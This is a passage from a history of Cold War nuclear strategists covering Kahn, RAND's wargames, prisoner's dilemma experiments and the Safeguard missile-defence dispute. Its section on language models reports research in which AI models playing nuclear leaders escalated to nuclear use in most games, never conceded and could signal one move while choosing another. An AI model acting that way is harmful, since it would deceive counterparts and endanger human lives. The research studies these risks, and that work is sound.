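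Kahn deserves credit for listing the seven optimistic assumptions behind this estimate, although readers remembered the table instead. He assumed that the political situation after the war would be favourable, that the survivors would get through the first months, and that the economy would keep running. He also assumed that no shortage of a vital product would hold everything up, that people would keep their habits of work and thrift, and that they would accept lower standards of health and safety. The seventh assumption was that the effects the study had left out would not matter. If each assumption independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be only 48 per cent.

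Kahn also asked how much harm from radiation a society could live with. He thought a war might raise the share of children born with serious defects from about 4 per cent to 5. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, collects in bone and can cause cancer decades later. He therefore suggested that people over 40 or 50 should eat the most contaminated food, since most of them would die of other causes before the cancer developed.

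The estimates mattered for foreign policy as well as for shelters. Kahn reported asking many Americans how many American deaths they would accept to keep the promise to defend Europe. After about fifteen minutes' discussion, most gave a figure between 10 and 60 million. By that reasoning, an American government that expected 160 million deaths would break the promise, and Soviet leaders would know it, but a government that could hold deaths to 10 million might keep it. In Schelling's terms, however, a government that could evacuate its cities and survive retaliation would also look more likely to strike first.

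### The Doomsday Machine

Kahn used a thought experiment to attack the idea that the most terrible threat is always the best deterrent. He imagined that for ten billion dollars the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on earth. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer and to sensors around the country. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device.

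Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The Doomsday Machine would meet most of these criteria better than any real force. An enemy could not hope that the president would lose his nerve, because the president would have no decision to make. This takes Schelling's idea of commitment to its extreme. But nobody could control the machine once it had started, and one failure would kill the whole human race. Kahn found that almost everyone rejected it, except a few scientists and engineers who thought only about maximizing deterrence.

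Kahn then asked how many deaths people would accept if three billion was too many. He believed that the United States and its allies would reluctantly risk one or two hundred million. He argued that anyone who relied on threats to destroy cities was already accepting a smaller Doomsday Machine, and should at least say what size they had in mind. This argument reveals an inconsistency in people's views about deterrence without needing evidence about wars. His postwar table is weaker because it depends on facts that nobody had.

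### Newman's attack and Kahn's reply

James Newman, a lawyer and writer on mathematics, reviewed the book in *Scientific American* in March 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and pretended to doubt that Kahn existed, since he could not believe anyone would think or write like that. His main objection was that calmly discussing whether 20 million deaths would be better than 40 million might make both seem like reasonable policies to readers.

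Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply, but its editor, Dennis Flanagan, declined it. Kahn responded in his second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He wrote that the Victorians had let the forced prostitution of girls continue partly because respectable people refused to discuss it. Similarly, he argued, thermonuclear war might be immoral, insane or unlikely, but it was still possible, and refusing to calculate its effects would do nothing to prevent it. He asked people who disliked RAND's cold reasoning whether they would prefer "a warm, human error".

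Kahn was right that ignorance offers no protection. If a war had come, a country with fallout shelters would probably have lost fewer people than one without them. But this does not justify his figures, and bad figures can be worse than none if they persuade a president that a risk is acceptable. Newman feared that talking about nuclear war as something to manage would make leaders readier to start one. Kahn's point does not answer that fear, which is about how people behave, and neither man had any evidence for it.

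### The escalation ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn arranged the possible stages of a conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs. It begins with an "ostensible crisis", in which governments hint that a dispute could become serious, and ends with "spasm or insensate war", in which each side fires everything it has. The rungs between them include broken diplomatic relations, conventional fighting, nuclear attacks meant as a demonstration, attacks on military targets and attacks on cities. Kahn marked six thresholds where he thought governments would hesitate. The threshold of nuclear use comes after the twentieth rung, so more than half of the ladder describes ways of fighting a nuclear war.

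An official who could think only of surrender or all-out war might use Kahn's escalation ladder to find a dozen steps in between. Kahn also used it to explain what he called escalation dominance, an advantage at a particular level of violence that leaves the opponent with no good reply except to go higher. He presented the ladder as a metaphor and did not claim that a crisis would escalate one rung at a time.

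Kahn's escalation ladder could help limit a war only if both sides had roughly the same ladder in mind. An American general might regard an attack on Soviet air bases as a moderate step, several rungs below an attack on cities, but a Soviet general might disagree after seeing how many people had died near the bases. Kahn wrote both sides' moves himself, so his scenarios could not reveal such a misunderstanding unless he had already thought of it.

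### Two Cold War Games

In a game, several people make the moves, and they can surprise one another and the person who designed it. In the mid-1950s RAND had two rival political games, both called the Cold War Game. John Emery compares them in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study based on RAND's archives.

The mathematics division tested its version in 1954. Olaf Helmer, who had suggested hiring social scientists, helped to design it. The players jointly managed 19 countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They could trade, make alliances, sabotage one another's economies, overthrow governments and go to war. Helmer wanted all the expert judgment to go into the rules. During play, he wrote, a person would act as "something like an analogue computer", receiving information and producing decisions. If the rules were good enough, the outcome could predict the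 results of an American strategy.

The players used nuclear weapons several times. One game opened with the United States and the Soviet Union dropping hydrogen bombs on each other. A third player, in charge of an imaginary Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, working with Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt, created a game with almost no fixed rules. Specialists on each country played its government and did what they thought it would probably do, while the American team could try any strategy it thought best. All the teams sent their moves secretly to referees, who could reject implausible moves and leak true or false information to the other side. A separate group played "Nature" and introduced events outside any government's control,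 such as a famine or the death of a leader.

RAND's social scientists played their crisis game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds lasted a few days each, and the third took a dozen staff about half their time for four weeks. Three senior State Department diplomats joined RAND's specialists for the fourth, and the 13 team members spent most of April 1956 on it. The Soviet team did best by being agreeable. When it avoided aggressive moves, the Western allies began to argue about whether to pay for new weapons. The French team's changes of government frustrated the American players as much as France's real ones frustrated diplomats.

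Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious and felt "a sense of crushing responsibility" once they had to make the decisions.

Emery attributes the difference to realism. In his view, the social scientists' game engaged the players' emotions, so they felt some of the weight of killing people even though they seldom discussed ethics. In the other game, the mathematicians had expressed deaths as percentages. Emery argues that self-interest cannot explain the difference, because it should have produced restraint in both games.

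A simpler explanation may be that the players understood the mathematicians' rules. In the table of bomb damage that Emery reproduces, an attack destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population if the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before. Otherwise, an ordinary attack destroyed 30 per cent of the capital and 15 per cent of the population. A country that waited and was bombed could therefore do only half as much damage to its enemy's population. In Schelling's model, it is sensible to attack first under these conditions.

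The two games also had different players, and the social scientists' referees could block moves that no real government would make. Each group played only a handful of rounds, and there is no usable recording of the mathematicians' play, so it is impossible to separate these causes. Emery says the mathematicians' reasons are uncertain. Still, the comparison shows that the design of a game can largely determine whether its players start a nuclear war. RAND's Robert Specht recognized at the time that a realistic game soon becomes too complicated to repeat, and that simplifying it enough to repeat leaves out much of what matters.

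### Games for officials

The social scientists' game spread further than their other work. Davison took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official, developed it with help from RAND. In *Political Gaming*, a U.S. Army War College talk from November 1959, the speaker admitted that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games, but said that universities and government were intensely interested. RAND also continued its gaming, and by 1964 Averch and Lavin were using three of its games in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* to examine how escalation in the games differed from escalation in real crises.

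Schelling brought crisis games into the Kennedy administration. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he ran them for officials at Camp David. The controllers gave the teams one provocation after another but could not get them to start a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then ran a regular series of games in the Pentagon, with teams of senior officials and their staff.

One game in that series, SIGMA II-64, dealt with Vietnam and was played in September 1964, with McGeorge Bundy and General LeMay among the players. In the game, American bombing did not break North Vietnam's will to fight, and the United States sent more and more troops. The real bombing campaign began about six months later and had much the same result. The game was a good warning to officials, but one success does not prove that games can predict wars. Officials who disliked the outcome could also blame it on the people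 who had played North Vietnam.

Researchers have since used the records of such games to study why people hold back from using nuclear weapons. According to Emery, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 games played between 1958 and 1972 by diplomats, officers and civilian strategists. Players used nuclear weapons in only two. They were reluctant even when the opponent had none or when using them would have brought a military advantage. In one of the two games where players used them, American troops were close to a serious defeat, and the players later regretted the decision.

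Pauly (2018) found in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* that the players wanted to avoid retaliation, but also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better. They rarely said that nuclear weapons were immoral. Experienced officials were more reluctant than other players. These findings suggest that fear of retaliation, the centre of Brodie's theory, was only part of what restrained American officials.

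If the 26 games were independent samples of the same kind of crisis, two cases of nuclear use would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 25 per cent. The players also knew that nobody would die, which could have made them more reckless than real leaders. But they could also have been more careful, because colleagues were watching and they were far less frightened than they would have been in a real crisis. Nearly two-thirds of the 77 participants who answered a questionnaire about the MIT games reported intense or extreme emotional involvement, so they at least took the games seriously.

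Economists had raised a similar problem about experiments on shopping. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, quotes W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, who argued in 1942 that answers to hypothetical questions were worthless because a person "cannot know how he would react". They wanted subjects to make real choices with real consequences. Researchers could not arrange such choices for nuclear war, but they could for the abstract games that some people used to describe the arms race.

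### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In January 1950 the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma to find out whether people would play as John Nash's theory predicted. Nash, a young mathematician who also worked for RAND, had defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only his own.

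According to Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners' Dilemma*, the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics division, played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could communicate only through their moves. The payoffs were in pennies, with Alchian's listed first.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
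| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Alchian and Williams each gain by defecting, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect in every round, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Roth reports that Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65 cents.

Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated in 68 of 100 rounds and Williams in 78. Combined with the earnings, these figures mean that both players cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. Alchian defected alone in 18 rounds and Williams in eight.

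The players also wrote comments as they went. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect, while Williams saw early on that they could both gain by cooperating. Once they were mostly cooperating, Alchian still defected occasionally because he disliked earning less than Williams. Williams would punish him in the next round, and once called him "a shady character". They cooperated from round 83 to round 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100, when neither could punish the other any more.

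Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies, and that a split-the-difference rule might predict their behaviour better. Nash objected that they had not tested his theory properly, because a hundred rounds between the same two people were one long game, in which a strategy includes a plan for reacting to the other player's moves. He described a pair of strategies in which each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good.

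The payoffs show why this works. By defecting first, Alchian gains an extra half-penny immediately but loses half a penny in every later round, so he loses overall if more than one round follows. Williams gains a penny and then loses half a penny a round, so he loses overall if more than two rounds follow. Near a known end, though, a player gains by defecting. If both players will defect in round 100, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Nash thought 100 rounds were too many for people to reason this far back. He called his strategies "very nearly at equilibrium" and said they would be a true equilibrium if the stopping point were uncertain.

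For example, suppose that after each round there is a fixed chance q of another round. The expected number of further rounds is q ÷ (1 − q). Alchian has no reason to defect first if q is at least one-half, and Williams has none if q is at least two-thirds.

Nash proposed changing opponents after every round and keeping the results secret until the end, so that players could not punish or reward each other. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation. Nash had the stronger argument about what they had tested, and his account also predicts the breakdown of cooperation at the end of the game. But he too was surprised by how much money the players had wasted, and wrote that he "would have thought them more rational".

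The trial involved two colleagues and very small sums, so its cooperation rate is weak evidence about people in general. Flood (1958) reported it in *Some Experimental Games*, along with several other studies of games and bargaining. Lave (1960) reviewed later experiments for RAND in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* and found that some had produced little cooperation even over many rounds. He attributed the conflicting results mainly to differences in technique between economists and psychologists.

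Nash's point matters more for nuclear strategy than the percentages do. An arms race has many rounds, since each government can respond to the other's new weapons year after year, and either can lose future cooperation by cheating. A surprise attack meant to disarm the enemy is more like the last round, because the attacker hopes the victim cannot reply. Evidence that people learn to cooperate in repeated games therefore gives some hope for arms control, but much less for a crisis in which a government thinks it has one last chance to act.

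### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have recently replaced human players with large language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. His simulation, the Kahn Game, has 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options without numbers.

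Each model played six games against each of its rivals and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. It then publicly signalled what it intended and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

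In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two occurred when the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's less extreme nuclear options to the maximum. Those two cases resemble Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance".

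The opponent reduced its level of escalation after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's play depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it usually kept escalation low and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. Gemini had predicted restraint in two of these games, partly because of GPT-5.2's earlier moves. This resembles Alchian's defection in round 99, since in both cases a player who knew when the game would end had less to lose by making an enemy. But Payne used different stories for the games with deadlines, so he could not fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story.

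Payne suggests that OpenAI's safety training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, made GPT-5.2 restrained until it faced certain defeat. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this without access to the company's training data. His results show that testing a model in one situation may poorly predict how it will act in another.

Language models used nuclear weapons in 20 of Payne's 21 games and people used them in two of Pauly's 26, but the rules were too different to conclude from this that models are far readier than people to use them. In the Kahn Game, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought an extra advantage. A lead of five points won the game outright. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and gained nothing directly in return. Payne also told the models that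 one of the leaders was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, and one of his scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

In these respects Payne's simulation was closer to the RAND mathematicians' game than to the social scientists'. People used nuclear weapons in the mathematicians' game too. A fair comparison between people and models would need people to play the Kahn Game under the same rules, and Payne had no human players. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which national security experts and language models faced the same US–China crisis. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive and more sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. This is better evidence that models and people behave differently, though it comes from a single scenario and older models.

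Payne's sample is also small, and newer versions have since replaced all three models he tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to calling such simulations wargames. They argue that a wargame exists to study human judgment, including how people argue with their colleagues and explain themselves afterwards, while games between language models provide data only about language models. Payne is more hopeful that models could help to explore how crises develop, but he agrees that researchers would first have to establish where the models reason as people do.

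Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible reason for the escalation. Published writing on nuclear strategy, including that of Brodie, Schelling and Kahn, is mostly about threats and resolve. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it, and they keep their doubts for private meetings. The public record would therefore give a model much more training text about how to make a nuclear threat than about how to accept a defeat.

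## The record of who was believed: appointments, testimony and public disputes

No nuclear war had tested the strategists' methods, so their influence depended on which officials believed them. They gained an important believer in January 1961, when Robert McNamara became secretary of defense and began hiring from RAND.

### RAND in the Pentagon

Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, became comptroller of the Department of Defense, in charge of its budget. Alain Enthoven worked under him on systems analysis. Henry Rowen, an economist who had worked on the air-base study, became a deputy assistant secretary for international security affairs. People called McNamara's new analysts the "Whiz Kids".

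Hitch's post gave RAND's methods the most power. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had largely planned their own forces within their shares of the budget. Hitch grouped weapons by purpose, which put the Air Force's bombers and missiles next to the Navy's missile submarines as different ways of doing the same job. McNamara could then ask where another billion dollars would buy the most warheads that could be delivered after a surprise attack. RAND's economists had spent ten years on such questions, and the services now had to answer them to get funding.

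Generals and admirals lost more from this change than physicists did. *Moscow's Defense Intellectuals* (Lambeth, 1990), which Lambeth wrote as a Harvard student in 1970, argued that modern weapons had weakened the "purely military viewpoint" because they were so complicated and had to compete with other national priorities for money. Physicists kept control of weapons development. Three of them, Herbert York, Harold Brown and John Foster, successively directed the Pentagon's defense research and engineering from the late 1950s into the 1970s.

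On 10 February 1961, three weeks after McNamara took office, RAND's William Kaufmann briefed him on counterforce. Kaufmann was a political scientist who had studied and taught at Yale before joining RAND in 1956. SAC then favoured answering even a conventional Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear attacks on all the major military and civilian sites in the Soviet Union and its allies. Those attacks could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Kaufmann proposed attacking military targets first and sparing the cities, much as Brodie had suggested in the early 1950s.

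McNamara put parts of the proposal into his strategy and announced it in a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962. Within a few years, however, he was using assured destruction to decide how large the nuclear force should be. The briefing is good evidence that the Pentagon's top officials would listen to a RAND analyst, but not that the analyst had permanently changed McNamara's mind.

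RAND's analysts could be heard without holding government posts. Wohlstetter shared a colleague's draft paper with Rowen at the Pentagon, and in 1963 Brodie, by then on bad terms with Wohlstetter, accused him of a security violation. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), an admiring edition of Wohlstetter's writings, reports that McNamara gave him the Department of Defense's highest honour in February 1965. Wohlstetter was the first person from outside the department to receive it.

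### The quarrel over expertise

While his colleagues were starting work at the Pentagon, Wohlstetter argued in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (1963) and "Strategy and the Natural Scientists" (1964) that physicists' scientific skill gave them no authority on strategy. A physicist who says that two countries with hydrogen bombs will not fight is also making claims about bases, warning times and chains of command, which his training does not cover. Listeners may not notice this because of his reputation.

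Wohlstetter also complained, in a 1963 passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, that people in the public debate kept offering a choice between two extremes, such as disarming or facing "world annihilation". He wrote that nobody could see far into the future of technology or politics, so readers should distrust any sweeping prediction that came with a demand for sweeping action. His criticism applied equally to people who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could attack the United States. Wohlstetter had issued urgent warnings himself, but they concerned particular bases over a few years and came with a list of fixes.

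Blackett had already argued against the strategists in a 1961 essay, "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking". He said they had no combat records like those he had used in the war, so their assumptions determined their answers.

Blackett also accused the strategists of inconsistency because they advised Western governments to prepare for anything Soviet forces could do, yet expected Soviet planners to rely on the West's good intentions. In a passage reprinted in The New York Review of Books, he called it absurd to expect an enemy to base its policy on "our own estimate of our moral character". This is a serious objection to anyone who wanted a powerful counterforce and thought Soviet leaders should not worry about it, but it is less fair to Schelling and Ellsberg, whose models included the enemy's fear of an American attack.

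In a 1985 letter to the same magazine, Wohlstetter replied that Blackett had been inconsistent too. In the 1940s Blackett had written that a determined people could learn to endure atomic bombing as the Germans had endured ordinary bombing, but by 1961 he was relying on the threat to bomb Soviet cities. But the hydrogen bomb had given him a good reason to change his mind.

The other leading British critic was Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence. He had trained in medicine and studied the behaviour of apes before he advised Allied air commanders during the war. He recalled that the commanders had the sense not to ask for his opinion on military matters until he had learned what happened in actual operations. Zuckerman thought the strategists lacked this experience. He criticised them in print from 1962, when *Foreign Affairs* published "Judgment and Control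 in Modern Warfare", until the 1980s.

Zuckerman (1964), in *Scientists and Government*, reviewed the book that contained Wohlstetter's essay "Strategy and the Natural Scientists". He called the essay petulant as well as eloquent, and objected that it described scientists' failings as policymakers without giving any reason to think that economists or students of politics were better. He also complained that Wohlstetter had chosen to attack Blackett, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the novelist C. P. Snow, who did not represent the thousands of scientists working for the British government.

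Wohlstetter gave his best reply in the 1985 letter, where he wrote that the researchers on the air-base study included an aeronautical engineer, a civil engineer who had built overseas bases, two specialists in military logistics and costs, and a former combat bombardier. They had also seen the Air Force's plans and the results of its exercises. He thought this compared well with the knowledge of apes that Zuckerman had when he began working on bombing.

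The two men had more in common than either admitted, since both had entered the subject as outsiders and learned from the armed forces' data. Wohlstetter had good data on distances, costs and radar coverage, so Blackett was wrong if he thought the strategists had only assumptions. But nobody had data on how a nuclear war would go or what would make a Soviet leader start one. Zuckerman, whose experience was of conventional bombing, had none either.

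Brodie took a position between the two camps in "The Scientific Strategists", an essay in the same 1964 book. He argued that civilians from outside the natural sciences could use scientific method to study strategy. Zuckerman found his account of the method vague and suspected it had little in common with what natural scientists do. Brodie had admitted in 1956 that an adviser on the hardest policy questions could not prove his opinion. He was defending trained judgment aided by analysis, and calling it "scientific" made it sound more certain than he had said it was in 1956.

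Brodie also wrote that relations between the strategists and their military clients had on the whole been "thoroughly good and mutually profitable". Those relations gave RAND information that Blackett could not get, and also gave outsiders a reason to wonder how independent RAND was. Zuckerman quoted Brodie's phrase with obvious irony.

### Five per cent or twenty-five

The quarrel moved to the US Senate in 1969. President Nixon wanted to build Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles that would protect American land-based missiles from a Soviet first strike. His opponents included Hans Bethe, Herbert York and four former presidential science advisers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971). The Federation also opposed Safeguard. Wohlstetter joined the former secretary of state Dean Acheson and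 the former official Paul Nitze in a committee supporting the system, and supplied most of the technical argument for it from outside the government.

The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The administration expected the Soviet Union to have about 420 large SS-9 missiles by the mid-1970s, each with three 5-megaton warheads that could be aimed at different silos. Wohlstetter calculated that only 5 per cent of the Minuteman force would survive an attack by these missiles. George Rathjens, who had evaluated weapons for the government, put the figure at 25 per cent or more.

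Doty (1972) wrote in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* that high-school mathematics was enough for the calculation, and that the two men would have got the same answer from the same assumptions. Doty was a Harvard biochemist who sympathised with Safeguard's opponents, but a simplified example supports his claim. The example assumes that 500 Soviet missiles carry 1,500 warheads and that one missile in five fails. The table gives the share of 1,000 silos that would survive.

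| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Failed missiles not replaced | Every failed missile replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 17% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |

In the middle column, half the silos have two warheads aimed at them and half have one, and a fifth of all the warheads never arrive. In the last column, the attacker learns which missiles have failed and sends others to the same targets. About 1,200 warheads work, so every silo receives at least one and 200 silos receive a second. These two assumptions alone change the answer from about a quarter to about a twentieth.

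The chance in the first column depends mostly on the warhead's accuracy. The formula that Wohlstetter and Hoffman had used for bomber shelters gives a warhead a 94 per cent chance of destroying its target if its lethal radius is twice its typical error, but only 79 per cent if the error is a third larger. Both sides in the 1969 dispute were guessing the accuracy of warheads that the Soviet Union had not yet tested, and they disagreed about how much blast a Minuteman silo could withstand.

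The experts argued most about reprogramming, their term for replacing failed missiles. Wohlstetter told a Senate committee there were "very familiar, well-known methods" of doing it. Rathjens replied that he knew of no evidence the Soviet Union used such a technique, and did not believe the United States did. An attacker would have to detect each failure, choose a spare missile and give it a new target, all within seconds. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the president but had stayed out of the public debate, thought the method possible in principle. He said that if he were planning a first strike, he would rather have enough warheads to send two to every silo.

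### Whether Safeguard would help

Rathjens conceded that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s, but he argued mainly that Safeguard would do very little about it. According to Doty, Safeguard's supporters concentrated on whether the missiles needed protection, and its opponents on whether it could protect them.

The opponents argued that Safeguard would be useful only against a Soviet force within a narrow range of sizes. Suppose that the United States needs 300 of its 1,000 silos to survive, that each arriving warhead destroys a different silo, and that Safeguard can stop 100 warheads. Enough silos would survive an attack by 700 or fewer warheads without Safeguard, and too few would survive an attack by more than 800 even with it. With three warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union could go from 700 warheads to more than 800 by building 34 more missiles. That would take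 about eight months at 50 missiles a year, the rate the administration thought possible.

Safeguard also relied on a few large radars, which Soviet missiles could attack first. Even if every Minuteman had been destroyed, American submarines could still have retaliated. Wohlstetter's side replied that the country should keep all three parts of its deterrent (bombers, submarines and land-based missiles) and that nothing else was available to protect the missiles. These were reasons to look for a defence, but they did not answer the objections to Safeguard.

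In August 1969 Safeguard survived the critical Senate vote by 51 to 50. A year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon admitted that the Soviet threat might grow beyond what Safeguard could handle and began to develop the kind of smaller, cheaper radars its critics had recommended. Rathjens's estimate also looked better with time, since by the end of 1971 the Federation knew of no confirmed Soviet test of separately aimed warheads.

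### A professional society gives its verdict

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) to investigate his opponents' professional conduct. The society appointed a committee of six, but the opponents declined to take part because Wohlstetter was a member of ORSA and they were not. By the Federation's count, the council voted eight to five to release the committee's report. The report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal.

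The committee praised Wohlstetter's calculation and criticised Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. It also found fault with five other opponents of Safeguard. Rathjens had made at least one mistake, saying that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviet Union could replace all its failed missiles when Wohlstetter had apparently assumed that it could not replace 15 per cent of them. Howard Margolis, an analyst who wrote a long account of the debate, thought that Rathjens had at first overstated how safe Minuteman was, but had publicly retreated two months before the vote.

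The journal printed letters from both camps as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Leslie Edie, a vice-president of ORSA, argued that a profession may criticise outsiders who use its methods. He wrote that statisticians could properly judge the statistics in Alfred Kinsey's studies of sex whether or not Kinsey called himself a statistician. The editor added that Rathjens had listed operations analysis among his specialities in a directory of scientists. Edie also said that the committee had to limit its inquiry somehow, and had known that the number of surviving Minuteman missiles was only a small part of the question of deterrence.

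Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst, welcomed the report's general guidelines but wanted no association with its findings on the debate. He accused the committee of choosing the wrong framework, the "cardinal sin" of his field. The calculations were meant to help planners decide how much protection, if any, Minuteman needed as one part of the American deterrent. The committee had noticed that the debate neglected this question and called the neglect a basic failure, but then went back to checking the calculations. At RAND, Quade and Wohlstetter had warned analysts against the same error.

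Doty saw a double standard. The committee accepted reprogramming because Wohlstetter had not claimed that either country could do it yet, and it spent nine pages suggesting how it might work. But it was much stricter with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who doubted that Soviet submarines could keep Minuteman missiles in their silos by exploding warheads above them. The committee said that anyone who challenged this "pin-down" attack had to consider every reasonable version and show that none would succeed, which nobody could do for an attack that had never been tried.

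There were also doubts about the committee's independence. One of its members, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Rathjens had earlier removed him from a position at another research institute. Donald Rumsfeld, then a White House adviser, wrote to ORSA's president, Robert Machol, to thank him for "a magnificent service". Rumsfeld expected experts to be more careful when they testified to Congress, but Doty feared that fewer would be willing to testify. Philip Morse, a physicist and ORSA's first president, threatened to resign from the society.

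The committee showed that Rathjens had been careless with the numbers he gave the Senate. But his mistake about reprogramming did not affect his main argument, and neither his estimate nor Wohlstetter's could show whether Safeguard was worth building. Machol still thought the Senate debate was healthy. His 1982 retrospective, *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, described it as the first time anyone had fully explored the technical arguments over such a decision in public.

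Blackett had predicted a dispute like this one in 1961. He warned that people might reuse the same arguments to show that the nuclear balance was unstable, however much the weapons improved. By 1969 the missiles were in silos, as RAND had recommended, and Wohlstetter was arguing that they too were vulnerable. This repetition is a good reason for caution, but it does not make the later warning false. Accurate missiles with several warheads were a new danger to silos, and Rathjens and Panofsky both accepted that silos would not protect Minuteman forever.

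### Where scientists kept their authority

Scientists had more influence on missile defence than the Senate vote suggests. In January 1967 President Johnson met McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and all past and current presidential science advisers and directors of defense research. He asked the scientists whether a defence of the whole country against a Soviet attack would work, and whether he should build one. According to Doty, they unanimously said no. Some favoured a small system against China.

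That September McNamara announced Sentinel, a light national missile defence against a possible Chinese attack. When the Army began acquiring land for it near Boston, Chicago and other cities, residents objected, and scientists who had left government helped them campaign against it. Nixon then replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. He publicly accepted the scientists' argument, which they had made for years, that even the heaviest defence of American cities could not prevent catastrophic losses in an all-out Soviet attack.

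In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each to two small missile-defence sites. Scientists had been urging such an agreement since the early 1960s, partly in private talks with their Soviet counterparts, and Doty credited those talks with helping to change Soviet opinion. The Nixon administration had defended Safeguard as a bargaining chip for the negotiations, so Safeguard's supporters could also claim some credit for the treaty.

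Physicists also remained central to the test ban. Governments could not agree on a treaty without knowing whether instruments would detect a violation, and no economist or political scientist could tell them. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where detection was hardest. Bethe and Teller had shown, however, that physicists who agreed about the instruments could still disagree about the treaty.

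A policy on test detection or missile defence could fail for physical reasons, such as a seismograph that could not tell an explosion from an earthquake or a radar that could not survive a blast. Officials who ignored the physicists risked signing a treaty they could not check or paying for a system that would not work. Decisions about how many bombers to buy or what to threaten in a crisis depended much less on physics, and the strategists had little competition from scientists on those questions.

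### How much did the strategists change?

Wohlstetter was certain that his work had changed military decisions, and he gave dates in his letter to The New York Review of Books. He and his colleagues began briefing the Air Force on the air-base study in the spring of 1953. SAC adopted the main recommendation in a new emergency war plan that October, the Air Force Council endorsed it in November, and SAC practised it in exercises over the next two years. He put the savings at 9 billion dollars. He had reason to emphasise his success, but he named the offices involved, so an invented story would have been easy to expose.

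Zuckerman replied that he had never heard of the study until he read Gregg Herken's *Counsels of War*, the history that had started the argument. He added that in all his years of work on British and NATO nuclear policy, nobody in authority had mentioned Wohlstetter's name to him. His ignorance of the study proves little, because the Air Force had kept it secret from foreigners. But Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror" had been public since 1959, so Zuckerman's recollection that nobody mentioned him suggests that the strategists had much less influence on policy in Europe than in Washington.

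The journalist Thomas Powers, writing in the same exchange, said the strategists dominated the public debate but the military jealously guarded the war planning. In his view, the strategists mainly influenced secretaries of defense, who needed words to explain why it was "safe to have weapons it was too dangerous to use".

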